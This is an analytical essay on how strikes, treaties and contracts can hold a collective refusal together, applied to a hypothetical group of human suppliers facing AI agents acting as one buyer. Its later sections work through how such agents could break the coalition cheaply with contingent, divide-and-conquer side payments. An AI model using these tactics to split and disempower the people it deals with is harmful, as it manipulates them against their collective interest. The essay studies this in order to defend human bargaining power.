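# Treaty and contract devices for holding a collective refusal together

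## What a collective refusal is and three ways it fails

A collective refusal is an arrangement in which several people, firms or states withhold something from a party that wants it until that party offers better terms. Workers do this when they strike. Acting together can win terms that none of them would get alone, but each participant may do better still by dealing with the other side while the rest hold out. People who draft treaties and contracts have long worked on this problem. Their devices include agreements that bind nobody until enough parties have joined, pledges that lapse if too few others pledge, trade bans against outsiders, and contracts that forbid separate deals. A newer question is whether any of these could hold a group of humans together against AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, including negotiating and paying) that offered private gains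 to anyone who made a separate deal.

A refusal coalition is a group whose members agree to withhold something from another party until it grants better terms. A member who stops refusing and deals with that party becomes a leaver. If the other party pays members to leave, it is called an outside buyer.

In a strike, the members withhold labour. Lenders can form a refusal coalition too. When a company cannot repay its loans and asks its lenders to accept less, they may get a better proposal if they all say no, but the company may respond by promising a few of them earlier repayment if they say yes. The people whose work goes into AI systems are a third case. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and a journalist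 or researcher selling alone earns little. They want such producers to pool their data in joint ventures, negotiate licences as a group, and block AI companies from training on the material without a deal. One obstacle they identify is that competition authorities may see sellers who agree on terms as a cartel.

### Why the other side has to need it

A refusal gives bargaining power only if the other side needs what the members withhold. Economists call the position each party ends up in when talks fail its disagreement point, and no party accepts a deal worse than that. A refusal coalition tries to worsen the other side's disagreement point. If the other side can buy elsewhere, the members give up income without gaining bargaining power.

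Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models this simply. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share *x*. As long as humans get enough to keep working, each unit the AI holds yields an amount *κ* of whatever the AI is pursuing, so the AI gets *κ*(1 − *x*). Without humans, the AI keeps the whole unit but is only a fraction *θ* as productive, so it gets *κθ*. An AI that does not care about humans will therefore agree only if 1 − *x* is at least *θ*, which limits the human share to 1 − *θ*. If the AI would be 70 per cent as productive alone, humans can get at most 30 per cent. The capability term *κ* cancels out. In this model, the AI's ability to manage without people weakens the human side, and whether that ability will keep growing is a separate question. Humans can also raise the limit on their share through the losses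 they can impose on the AI if talks fail.

Mohseni also proves that if the AI can buy the input from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another, so each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. A coalition that jointly controls the input avoids this, which is the main economic case for refusing together.

American strikes give some idea of what happens when the other side has alternatives. According to the NLRB (the federal labour board), US law bars employers from firing workers for striking over pay or conditions but lets them hire permanent replacements. Strikers who ask to return cannot reclaim their jobs while replacements fill them, but they have a right to be recalled when suitable jobs open up. In 1981 President Reagan went further and fired 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, then quickly replaced them. Equitable Growth's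 *The once and future role of strikes in ensuring U.S. worker power* links that episode to the wider use of replacement hires and the decline of strikes. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* found that from 1980 to 1989 unions struck less often where the predicted risk of replacement was higher. It estimated that a ban on replacements would have raised the frequency of strikes from 1982 on by 3 percentage points, or 30 per cent.

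Strikers also used to gain more in wages. In *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions*, Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024) found gains of 5 to 10 per cent before the 1980s and none on average afterwards. They attribute the change partly to broad shifts in the labour market, so replacement is probably only part of the reason. Still, one would expect this pattern if employers had come to need their particular workers less.

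### Ten suppliers and their payoffs

Suppose ten suppliers sell to a group of AI agents that act as a single buyer. Refusing to sell costs a supplier 2 in lost income, whether or not the refusal succeeds. The agents need at least three suppliers, so they give in if eight or more refuse. They then concede terms worth 6 to each of the ten suppliers, including any that never refused. This costs the agents 60 in total, which they accept only because going without would cost them more.

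What a supplier should do depends on how many of the other nine refuse:

| Other suppliers refusing | Net payoff from refusing | Net payoff from not refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | −2 | 0 |
| exactly 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 4 | 6 |

Within the group, the concession is a public good, meaning that nobody can shut others out of it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Public goods are hard to fund, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives an example in which Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100 and the station costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If one pays alone, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Not paying is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other person does, so the station never gets built.

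The ten suppliers are in a less hopeless position, because neither of their choices is dominant. Refusing is better for a supplier when exactly seven others refuse, and worse otherwise. There are therefore two kinds of stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

Two outcomes are stable. In the first, nobody refuses and everyone gets 0. A supplier who refused alone would get −2. In the second, exactly eight refuse. Each of the eight nets 4 and would drop to 0 by leaving, since seven refusals are not enough. The two outsiders each net 6 and would drop to 4 by joining. No other number is stable. With nine or ten refusing, any one of them could go from 4 to 6 by stopping. With one to seven refusing, each of them nets −2 and could get 0 by stopping.

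Counting the suppliers together, eight refusals bring in 44 and ten bring in 40, because the ninth and tenth refusals cost 2 each and win nothing extra. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, who first analysed games of this kind, proved that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium. So the good outcome is there, and it survives self-interest as long as nobody outside makes an offer. (Whether an agreement can keep its members when the gains rise gradually with each one, instead of arriving all at once at eight, is a harder matter.)

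### Nobody starts

The suppliers may never reach eight refusals. If none has refused yet, no supplier can improve things by refusing alone, because a refusal is worth making only once seven others have refused. A supplier who stays out for this reason need not be greedy. She might gladly refuse if she were sure of the other seven, but the risk of ending up with −2 stops her.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a magazine report about ice hockey players who didn't wear helmets. One player called this foolish but said he did it because the others did, and he thought nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets.

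The suppliers have a further difficulty, which is that somebody has to settle which eight refuse. There are 45 ways to choose them. Suppose the ten cannot talk beforehand and nothing marks out the two who should stay outside. They are then all in the same position, and the natural thing to look for is an equilibrium in which each refuses with the same probability. Refusing gains a supplier 6 only if exactly seven of the other nine refuse, and the chance of that is

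36 *p*⁷(1 − *p*)²,

where *p* is the probability that any one of them refuses. This is largest at *p* = 7/9, where it comes to about 0.306. The expected gain from refusing is therefore never above 6 × 0.306, or about 1.84, and refusing costs 2. Nobody refuses.

The refusal narrowly fails because the group is slightly too large. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved that when the threshold in this type of game is fixed, the chance of success falls as the group grows, even in the best symmetric equilibrium. In some cases, nobody contributes once the group exceeds a critical size, which is nine for the payoffs here. Nine suppliers who needed eight refusals could each refuse with a probability of about 93 per cent and would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. With ten suppliers and the same threshold, the chance of success is zero.

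The calculation is a worst case, because real suppliers can usually talk, and Nöldeke and Peña point out that people who deal with each other repeatedly can settle into roles. It still suggests that general enthusiasm for a refusal is a poor substitute for a list of who will refuse.

### Members free-ride

Now suppose all ten suppliers are refusing and each nets 4. One notices that the agents would still concede if only nine refused, so it stops refusing and nets 6. This is free-riding, which means enjoying what the refusal wins without bearing its cost. A second supplier can do the same without losing the concession. But if three stop at once, only seven are left refusing, the agents withdraw the concession, and those seven each net −2.

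Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century description of the underlying logic. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. When exactly eight suppliers refuse, each is in the position of Hume's neighbours. Each is a decisive member, one whose leaving alone would make the refusal fail, whereas no member is decisive when nine or ten refuse.

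Even in the stable group of eight, members have reason to resent the two outsiders, who net 6 while each member nets 4. In his own version of the problem, Schelling looked for the smallest coalition whose members gain by holding back together, and noted that they resent those who stay out and gain more. On the payoffs alone, a resentful member should still stay, because she would lose 4 by leaving, but people do not always do so. The encyclopedia's entry describes evidence of a "sucker effect", in which people are reluctant to contribute when others are getting a free ride. This can happen even when contributing would benefit them.

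The same entry treats the failure to start and free-riding as two forms of one problem, the incentive not to contribute. It helps to separate them when choosing remedies, as a change to the example shows. If the agents give in only when all ten refuse, free-riding becomes impossible, since anyone who stops refusing ends the concession for herself as well. But a lone refuser still loses 2, and "nobody refuses" is as stable as before.

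### An outside buyer pays members to leave

Suppose the suppliers overcome both difficulties. Exactly eight refuse, each knows the others will, and each nets 4 by staying. The agents then make one of them a private offer, a payment or favour for leaving that is not available to the whole group. If she leaves, she gives up 4, while the agents get the third supplier they need and save 60. Even a simple payment of anything between 4 and 60 would therefore leave both sides better off.

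A free-rider wants the refusal to succeed without her, while the supplier who sells her place knowingly accepts money to let it fail. Most of the damage is an externality, an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. The other seven members each go from 4 to −2 and the two outsiders each go from 6 to 0, a total loss of 54 for people who had no say in the sale.

The remedies for the earlier failures do not prevent bribery. Convincing each supplier that the other seven will refuse removes the fear of refusing alone, but it does not make a bribe less attractive. Persuading the agents to grant the concession only to suppliers who refused would end free-riding, but a buyer could still bribe any of the eight for a little over 4. To stop a buyer, the group needs a way to make leaving expensive or to make a single departure useless to the buyer.

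### Humans as a bargaining party

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. They list strikes and boycotts among the ways people steer the economy, and they expect unions to lose leverage as employers gain AI alternatives to workers. Vincent and colleagues are more hopeful about organising, at least for data.

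Mohseni treats humanity as a single bargaining party for most of his argument, then drops the assumption. Leverage then belongs to whoever controls what the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one of his computed examples, a small group with that control stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else comes to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier. The ten suppliers avoid this problem only because all of them receive the concession in the example. A real coalition, such as one of chip makers, might win good terms only for its own members.

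*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) is about firms that automate more than is good for them collectively, because each firm's automation harms the others through the market for their products. It considers whether private bargaining could fix this, including a scheme in which every worker has an AI agent to bargain for her. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers does not help, because the harm falls on other firms. Bargaining among the firms addresses the right problem but cannot keep all of them in an agreement. There are too many firms, and a contract cannot limit how much each one automates because its rivals cannot see or verify it. The ten-supplier example avoids this difficulty by assuming that everyone can tell who is refusing. A supplier who could sell to the agents in secret would be much harder to hold to any agreement.

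## Self-enforcing agreements and how many members they keep

Eight of the ten suppliers can keep refusing without being forced to, because each would lose by stopping. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when its members keep it out of self-interest. Governments have to rely on such agreements. A country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the treaty-breaker defend itself there or accept a punishment. Economists have therefore studied treaties, mainly those to cut pollution, to find out how large a self-enforcing group can be. In the simplest models, it can have only three members.

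### Testing whether a group will hold

The usual test comes from work on cartels, groups of firms that hold back output to keep the price up. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled an industry in which some firms form a cartel and the rest sell as much as they like at the cartel's price. The outsiders always earn more than the members because they sell more at the same price. A member may still do better by staying, because leaving would lower the price at which it sells.

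Let M(*k*) be what each member gets when the group has *k* members, and O(*k*) what each outsider gets. The group is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

O(*k* − 1) ≤ M(*k*)

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

M(*k* + 1) ≤ O(*k*)

The first line uses *k* − 1 because a member who leaves shrinks the group by one. The eight suppliers pass both tests, since a member would lose 4 by leaving and an outsider would lose 2 by joining.

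D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a single firm and adds others one at a time for as long as joining is profitable. When the process stops, no outsider wants to join, and the last firm to join has no reason to leave. Because the firms are identical, no other member has a reason to leave either.

The resulting cartel may be very small, though. In their worked example, only three firms stay in the cartel in any industry of four or more firms. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because one firm's exit does not affect the price.

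### Why only three countries stay

The same number turns up in pollution treaties. In *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (1995), a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, the economist Scott Barrett models ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution cut by any country is worth 10 to every country. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/8, so each further unit costs more than the last.

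A country acting alone keeps cutting until the next unit would cost it 10, which happens at 40 units. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another. With *k* members, each keeps cutting until the next unit costs 10*k*, which happens at 40*k* units. The payoffs are then:

| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
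| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 94,000 |
| 8 | 320 | 13,600 | 26,200 | 161,200 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The ten countries do best as a group if they all join the treaty. But if the other nine stay in, the tenth gets 20,000 by staying and 32,600 by leaving.

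To see where this stops, take a member of a group of *k* who is thinking of leaving. Her country would go back from cutting 40*k* units to cutting 40, which saves it 200(*k*² − 1). The other *k* − 1 members would no longer count her country's benefit, so each would cut 40 units less. Total cuts would fall by 80(*k* − 1), half of that from her own country and half from the others, and she would lose 800(*k* − 1) as a result. Her net gain from leaving is

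200(*k*² − 1) − 800(*k* − 1) = 200(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3).

A country's net gain from leaving is negative in a group of two, zero in a group of three, and positive in any larger group. What it saves by leaving grows with the square of the group's size, while what it loses grows only in proportion to the size. A third country is therefore indifferent about joining the first two, and Barrett assumes that it joins.

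The number of countries in the world does not appear in the formula, and changing the benefit or cost of a cut would change only the 200 at the front of it. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) derives the same limit and explains why the benefit and cost cancel. A larger benefit from each cut makes members cut more, which raises both the cost and the benefit of staying in.

A treaty with three members achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation among ten countries, and would achieve about 0.1 per cent if there were a hundred countries.

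### Large coalitions and small gains

The limit of three assumes that every further cut is worth as much as the last. If the benefit shrinks as the pollution comes under control, the stable number can be anything from zero to every country, depending on the costs and benefits. But *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), the article that made this argument well known, found that when many countries share a resource, most of them sign only if full cooperation would barely improve on what they would do alone. It concluded that treaties can do little for resources shared by many countries.

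Barrett acknowledges in the FAO report that these models are rather special and that the pattern may not hold in others, but he thinks it reflects the basic incentive to free-ride. When many countries share a problem, each causes only a small part of it, so the others can credibly threaten only a small punishment against a country that stays out.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows the pattern more clearly in a simpler model, where each country either cooperates or does not. In the plainest version, cooperating costs a country *c*, and each country that cooperates brings a benefit of *d* to every country. The stable group is the smallest one whose members gain by cooperating together, so its size is the first whole number above *c*/*d*. If one member left, the rest would do better to stop cooperating too.

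Suppose there are 150 countries. If cooperating costs a country 4 and gives every country 3, itself included, full cooperation would leave each with 446, but only two countries cooperate. If cooperating costs 149 and gives every country 1, all 150 cooperate, and each ends up with 1.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual example of a treaty that might seem to refute this, because nearly every country belongs to it. Barrett replies that a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. On his account, the hard part was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The final chapter of the FAO report cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which has four members, as a success among few countries.

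Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, argue that the pessimism depends on a narrow choice of cost curves. They prove that no more than three countries stay if every unit cut is worth the same and the cost of the next unit rises at a steady or increasing pace. Without the second condition, the stable group can be any size. A country with several ways of cutting pollution may well not meet that condition, since its costs can rise steeply under one technology and then level off when another becomes worth using. One extra member can then lead the whole group to make much larger cuts, which a country would lose by leaving.

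Actual treaties are a poor guide to who is right. According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average environmental agreement has 25 members, and more than three quarters of agreements have over five. Economists have called this a paradox, but one would also expect many countries to sign a treaty that required little of them. Barrett made the same point about the 1992 biodiversity convention. Almost every country signed it, which is equally consistent with a treaty that achieves full cooperation and one that records what countries would have done anyway. Laboratory experiments avoid this ambiguity, and Karp and Simon summarize them as giving moderate support to the prediction of low participation in the simplest game.

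### Punishing a leaver later

So far each country has decided once. Countries meet year after year, however, and can threaten to punish a leaver in later years.

The ten countries that cut 400 units each could agree that if any of them stops, all will go back to acting alone for good. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. A country that stops gets 36,200 in the first year, because the other nine have not yet reacted. After that it gets 3,800 a year instead of 20,000. It gains 16,200 once and loses 16,200 in every later year, so staying is better for any country that gives next year's payoff at least half the weight of this year's. The FAO report shows that this figure of one half is the same for any number of countries, so the limit of three seems no longer to apply.

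But nobody would want to carry out the threat. Once a country had stopped, all ten would be better off forgetting about it and starting again, and each would know this in advance. Barrett therefore requires an agreement to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the countries that have to punish a leaver must not prefer, as a group, to call off the punishment.

One strategy that can meet this requirement is called Getting-Even. Earlier game theorists had worked it out for two players, and Barrett extended it to larger groups. A country that stopped cooperating for one year must cooperate alone for the next year while the others take a year off. The others each receive *d* in that year at no cost. If they forgave the offender and went straight back to full cooperation among *N* countries, each would get *Nd* − *c*. They prefer to punish only if *d* is at least that large, so

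*N* ≤ 1 + *c*/*d*.

The limit is two countries when the cost is 4 and the benefit is 3, and 150 countries when the cost is 149 and the benefit is 1. These limits are the same as in the one-off version, so repetition does not raise them. Barrett also proved that no other strategy can sustain full cooperation among more countries in this model, though he says little about what partial cooperation might achieve.

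Repetition helps in some other models. In one from the FAO report, a one-off treaty keeps no members, while repeated play can hold up to 67 countries to full cooperation. A change in costs that raises the limit to 102 countries also cuts the gains from cooperating by more than half, so the trade-off between size and value remains.

### Members who foresee further exits

The stability test assumes that when one member leaves, the others stay. In *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022) object that this assumption treats countries as short-sighted. A government might reasonably consider which other members would leave if it did.

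Suppose five of the ten countries have joined. If one leaves, a second will follow, because leaving a group of four raises a member's payoff from 5,600 to 6,200. A country thinking of leaving the group of five can therefore foresee that it will end up outside a group of three, with 6,200. It gets 7,000 by staying, so it stays, and the group of five holds.

Groups of six and seven do not hold, because a member who leaves can expect to get 11,800 outside a stable group of five, more than members of either group get. A group of eight holds because its members get 13,600. If one left, others would follow until five remained, and the first to leave would get only 11,800. Eight members achieve about 76 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 12 per cent for three. Harstad reports a version by Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra in which the next stable sizes are 13 and 20.

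Vosooghi and colleagues modeled the world economy and climate with farsighted governments and allowed several coalitions to exist at once. They too found much larger coalitions than the usual test allows. In one version with very patient governments and fewer than 78 countries, the size of each coalition is a Tribonacci number, from a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three.

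These results depend on demanding assumptions. Harstad's illustration assumes that a country that leaves can never return. Each member must also be confident that the others will desert, and in the group of eight that confidence could easily be misplaced. After one exit, each of the remaining seven gets 11,000 and could expect 11,800 by leaving, which is a small incentive. If loyalty kept all seven in, the first country to leave would get 20,600, so their loyalty would make leaving more tempting.

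### How long the treaty lasts

Harstad and Marco Battaglini have a different explanation for large treaties, which starts from an apparent defect. Climate treaties usually limit emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. A country that has built plenty of wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for larger cuts at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest little when a negotiation is close. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

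A long treaty avoids the problem of low investment for most of its life. But if a country everyone expected to join stays away, the remaining members may sign for only one period and wait for it to join. Because they invest little during that period, pollution stays high and the absent country suffers too. The prospect of this harm makes significant participation feasible, according to the summary of *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016). Nobody has to make a threat, because the remaining members choose the short treaty in their own interest.

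Two conditions limit the size of the group. The first is that a member must lose enough from the short treaty to prefer joining. Let δ be the weight countries put on the next period, and let *x* measure how steeply the cost of clean technology rises compared with the cost of using less energy. When *x* is greater than δ, this condition allows at most

3 + 2δ/(*x* − δ)

members. If δ is 0.9 and *x* is 1, up to 21 countries can stay. If *x* is 2, technology matters less, so does the damage from a short treaty, and the limit falls to four. The second condition is that the remaining members must think one more country worth waiting for. In a very large group, or one that depends heavily on new technology, they may prefer to sign a long treaty without it.

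The explanation also depends on the treaty's details. Harstad's limit goes back to three if the treaty's length is fixed before countries decide whether to join. It also goes back to three if the treaty can specify investments, because the hold-up problem then disappears. He also reports a study by Thomas Eichner and Gilbert Kollenbach in which a different order of events removes that problem and the coalition is small again.

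In Kováč and Schmidt's *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (2019), large coalitions form because if even one country stays out, the others postpone the long-term agreement. Each country joins to avoid that delay.

### From cutting pollution to refusing a buyer

The limit of three does not apply to the ten suppliers. It arises because a larger treaty requires larger cuts from each member. A supplier either refuses or sells, and refusing costs her 2 however many others refuse. Barrett's yes-or-no model fits the suppliers better. In it, the stable group is the smallest one whose members gain by cooperating. If a refusal works only when enough people join, the stable group is exactly the number needed. For example, if the agents would give in to 80 refusals out of 100, a group of 80 would be stable.

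The suppliers also don't face Barrett's trade-off between a large group and a valuable one. In his model, when the benefit is larger, fewer countries are enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so the group shrinks. But the number of suppliers who must refuse depends on how many the other side can do without. If the concession were worth 600 to each supplier instead of 6, seven refusals would still win nothing and the group would still have eight members.

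Both points fail if the gains come gradually. They might do so in a refusal by people who supply training data, if each missing archive makes a model slightly worse and none is essential. The members would then be more like firms in a cartel, where one exit lowers the price a little and the stable group may be very small.

A bigger difference is that nobody in the pollution models pays countries to leave. With an outside buyer, a member compares staying with what she would get as an outsider plus the payment. The group holds only if

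O(*k* − 1) + payment ≤ M(*k*).

The agreement must then pass the original test by a large enough margin. The three-country treaty has a margin of zero, so any payment would break it. The eight suppliers have a margin of 4, while the buyer would save 60. Foresight does not widen their margin, because a supplier who leaves a group of eight already knows that the refusal will collapse.

Extra suppliers will also not stay in as a reserve, even if they foresee how the others will react. If all ten refuse and one stops, she can expect at most one more to follow, since the remaining eight will keep refusing, and she ends up with 6 instead of 4. The threat of delay does not help either. Nine suppliers who are already refusing gain nothing from a tenth, so they have no reason to wait for her unless they committed to it in advance.

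Later punishment could widen the margin a great deal. Under the grim strategy, with a weight of 0.9 on each following year, a country in the ten-member treaty values staying at 200,000 and leaving at 70,400. A buyer would have to pay it at least 129,600 to leave, more than six years' worth of cooperation. But the countries would want to call off this threat, and the suppliers would have the same problem. Getting-Even would require the leaver to refuse alone for a round while the other seven sold. A single refusal wins no concession, so the seven would get 0 from punishing her and 4 from taking her straight back.

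The suppliers could do better with a punishment that benefits the punishers. Suppose the refusal recurs every year and the suppliers take turns at the two places outside it, so that each averages 4.4 a year. A supplier who has left out of turn once could lose her turns for good, which would reduce her average to 4. The others would share her turns, so they would have no reason to relent. But a loss of 0.4 a year is a weak deterrent against a buyer with 60 to save, and it deters nobody if the agents need human suppliers only once or expect to manage without them soon.

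Unlike governments, suppliers may be able to rely on a court to enforce their agreement. Barrett warns against applying his theory to firms without care, because firms can write enforceable contracts where the law allows them to cooperate. Such a contract does not have to be self-enforcing, since it can impose a penalty large enough to make staying in the agreement the better choice. In many countries, however, the law forbids agreements of this kind between competitors.

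## Private offers that split a group

Paying one of the eight suppliers just over 4 can end a refusal worth 44 to all ten. The agents can pay far less if their offers depend on what other members do. Economists discovered this by studying other outsiders who gain from splitting a group, such as a monopolist that wants to keep a rival out or a developer who wants to sway a committee.

### A monopolist and its customers

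From the 1950s, Chicago school scholars argued that a monopolist could not profit by paying its customers to promise not to buy from a cheaper rival, because compensating them for giving up the rival's lower prices would cost more than the monopoly was worth. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley answered in 1991 that the monopolist need not compensate all of them, and Segal and Whinston developed the argument in 2000. Economists call the practice naked exclusion because the payments' only purpose is to keep the rival out.

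Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, use a version with two customers. The rival enters the market only if neither customer has signed an exclusive contract with the monopolist. If it enters, each customer gets 500 points and the monopolist gets 50. If it stays out, each customer gets 165 plus any payment for signing, and the monopolist gets 500 minus what it paid. Before any such payments, the monopolist therefore gains 450 points from keeping the rival out, and the customers lose 335 each, or 670 together.

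The customers are like a refusal coalition that fails unless both members hold out. If the monopolist has to offer both the same amount, it can be certain of success only by offering each more than 335, which it cannot afford. A lower offer may still work, because a customer who expects the other to sign will pay the monopoly price either way and has no reason to turn down the money. But if each expects the other to hold out, both can do so.

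A monopolist that can make different offers to different customers does not have to rely on pessimism. It offers one customer 336, which is worth accepting whatever the other does, and offers the other nothing. In a divide-and-conquer offer like this, the outsider pays some members enough that they are certain to leave, which makes holding out pointless for the rest.

If the monopolist approaches the customers one at a time, it should have to pay almost nothing. The first customer can work out that if she refuses, the monopolist will pay the second 336 points to sign. Refusing would gain her nothing, so she does better to accept even 1 point. Once she has signed, the second customer gets no payment.

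The agents could treat the eight suppliers the same way, offering one member 0.10 to leave. She knows that if she says no, they can approach the other members in turn until one accepts 4.10, which they would pay to save 60. She would then be refusing for nothing and end up with −2, so she takes the 0.10.

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) explains that an outsider who makes deals with a group keeps the total the deals produce, minus what each member could have had by refusing. The outsider therefore gains by making refusal worth less. Refusing is worth 4 to a supplier while the other seven keep refusing, and −2 once one of them has left the group. The agents could then, in principle, charge her almost 2 for permission to sell.

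One could try to stop this by requiring the outsider to treat everyone alike. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal 2003) found that the effect of such a ban depends on whether members become more or less eager to deal with the outsider when others do. The suppliers become more eager because a refusal that is going to fail costs them 2. If the agents had to make one flat offer to all eight, they would need to pay each 4.10 to be sure of success, or 32.80 in total. That is eight times the price of a single member but still well below 60, so the ban would compensate all eight members without saving the refusal.

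### Paying for decisive votes

An outsider can do as well even when everyone decides at the same time. Dal Bó (2000) proved in *Bribing Voters* that an outsider can sway a committee at no cost, even when every member opposes what the outsider wants.

In his example, three neighbours own a green space together, and a developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. The sale needs two yes votes, and each neighbour would lose *θ* if it went through. The developer promises to pay each neighbour slightly more than *θ* if he and exactly one other vote yes, which makes his vote decisive, and nothing otherwise.

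Each neighbour's vote decides the sale only if the other two split. In that case, his yes vote lets the sale through, but the developer pays him more than he loses. Voting yes is therefore never worse for him and sometimes better, so all three neighbours vote yes. Since no single vote was decisive, the developer keeps her promises and pays nothing.

The result holds for a committee of any size and for any voting rule short of unanimity. The developer can also make voting yes strictly better in every case by adding a tiny payment for yes votes that are not decisive.

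The suppliers are easier to split than the neighbours, because refusing costs them something even when it fails. Suppose the agents approach two of the eight, Ana and Ben. They promise each of them 4.10 for leaving if that exit is decisive, and 0.10 if the refusal would have failed anyway. The other six keep refusing. The payoffs, with Ana's first, are:

| | Ben stays | Ben leaves |
|---|---|---|
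| **Ana stays** | 4, 4 | −2, 4.10 |
| **Ana leaves** | 4.10, −2 | 0.10, 0.10 |

If Ben stays, Ana gets 4.10 by leaving and 4 by staying. If Ben leaves, she gets 0.10 by leaving and −2 by staying. Leaving is the dominant strategy for both of them. Both leave, so neither exit is decisive, and the agents pay 0.20 in total to save 60. Ana and Ben each end up with 0.10, down from 4 before the offers arrived.

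Buying two members is cheaper for the agents than buying one. A lone leaver is always decisive, so the agents would owe her 4.10. If a second member also leaves, neither exit is decisive, and the agents never owe the full price. Dal Bó's developer could likewise approach only some members of a large committee, as long as she approached at least one more than she needed.

This weakens the defence of recruiting more members than the refusal needs. Suppose all ten suppliers refuse, and only those who refuse get the concession, so nobody free-rides. The agents now need three members to leave, and flat offers would cost them 12.30. But they can instead promise four members 4.10 each if no more than three leave in total, and 0.10 each if more do. Leaving is again the dominant strategy for all four, so all four leave and the agents pay 0.40 in total.

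The agents do not need to know exactly what staying is worth to each member. They can promise 50 for a decisive exit because they do not expect to pay it. A ban on unequal treatment would not help either, since they could make everyone the same contingent offer, as Dal Bó's developer does.

### When splitting the group costs more

The members have to believe the promise of 4.10. Dal Bó assumes an outsider that deals with many committees over the years and wants a reputation for paying. He also considers members who disbelieve any set of promises that adds up to more than the outsider stands to gain. In a committee of three, the outsider can still succeed at almost no cost if its gain exceeds the combined losses of some two members. An outsider therefore benefits from looking rich, whereas buyers usually hide how much they can pay. The agents have 60 to save and would never owe more than 4.10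 to Ana and Ben, so this limit would not trouble them. If nobody trusted them at all, they could still pay one member 4.10 in advance. (Whether people would have grounds to trust an AI agent's promise is a separate question.)

The developer's offer also works only if she can see how each neighbour voted. Under a secret ballot, she can tie payments only to the result, so she must promise two of the three neighbours slightly more than *θ* each, and actually pay them. In a larger committee, she must fully compensate a bare majority. A secret ballot could protect workers voting on whether to strike, but not suppliers who are already refusing, because a buyer always knows who is selling to it.

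The suppliers might benefit a little if they could not see one another leave. The agents could tell Ana that Ben had already left, and she would be unable to check whether they owed her 4.10 or 0.10. She might then insist on a flat price.

Secret offers are harder to assess. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if each member sees only her own offer and does not change her beliefs about the others' offers when she receives an unexpected one. Exclusion can still happen without such offers. Boone and colleagues predict that, under the same assumption, the monopolist in their game offers both customers nothing and both sign, each expecting the other to sign.

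Ana and Ben can promise each other to stay, but if the promise isn't binding, each will still do better by leaving. Dal Bó therefore considers a committee whose members sign a binding agreement before any offers arrive. In one such agreement, members who vote yes must pay those who vote no. By raising this penalty, members can raise the price of swaying them until it equals everything the outsider stands to gain. For this to work, they need money to lose and someone to enforce the agreement.

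The trick also fails if the outsider needs everybody. When a sale requires unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer has to compensate all three neighbours in full. The suppliers would be in the same position if the agents needed all ten of them. Any supplier could then win the concession by refusing alone, so the agents would have to pay each of the ten more than 4. That comes to over 40, most of what the agents would save.

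If only one particular supplier is indispensable, she has a veto, but it protects the others less. The agents have to pay her in full, because no second offer can make her exit redundant. But her price covers only her own loss, however much everyone else loses.

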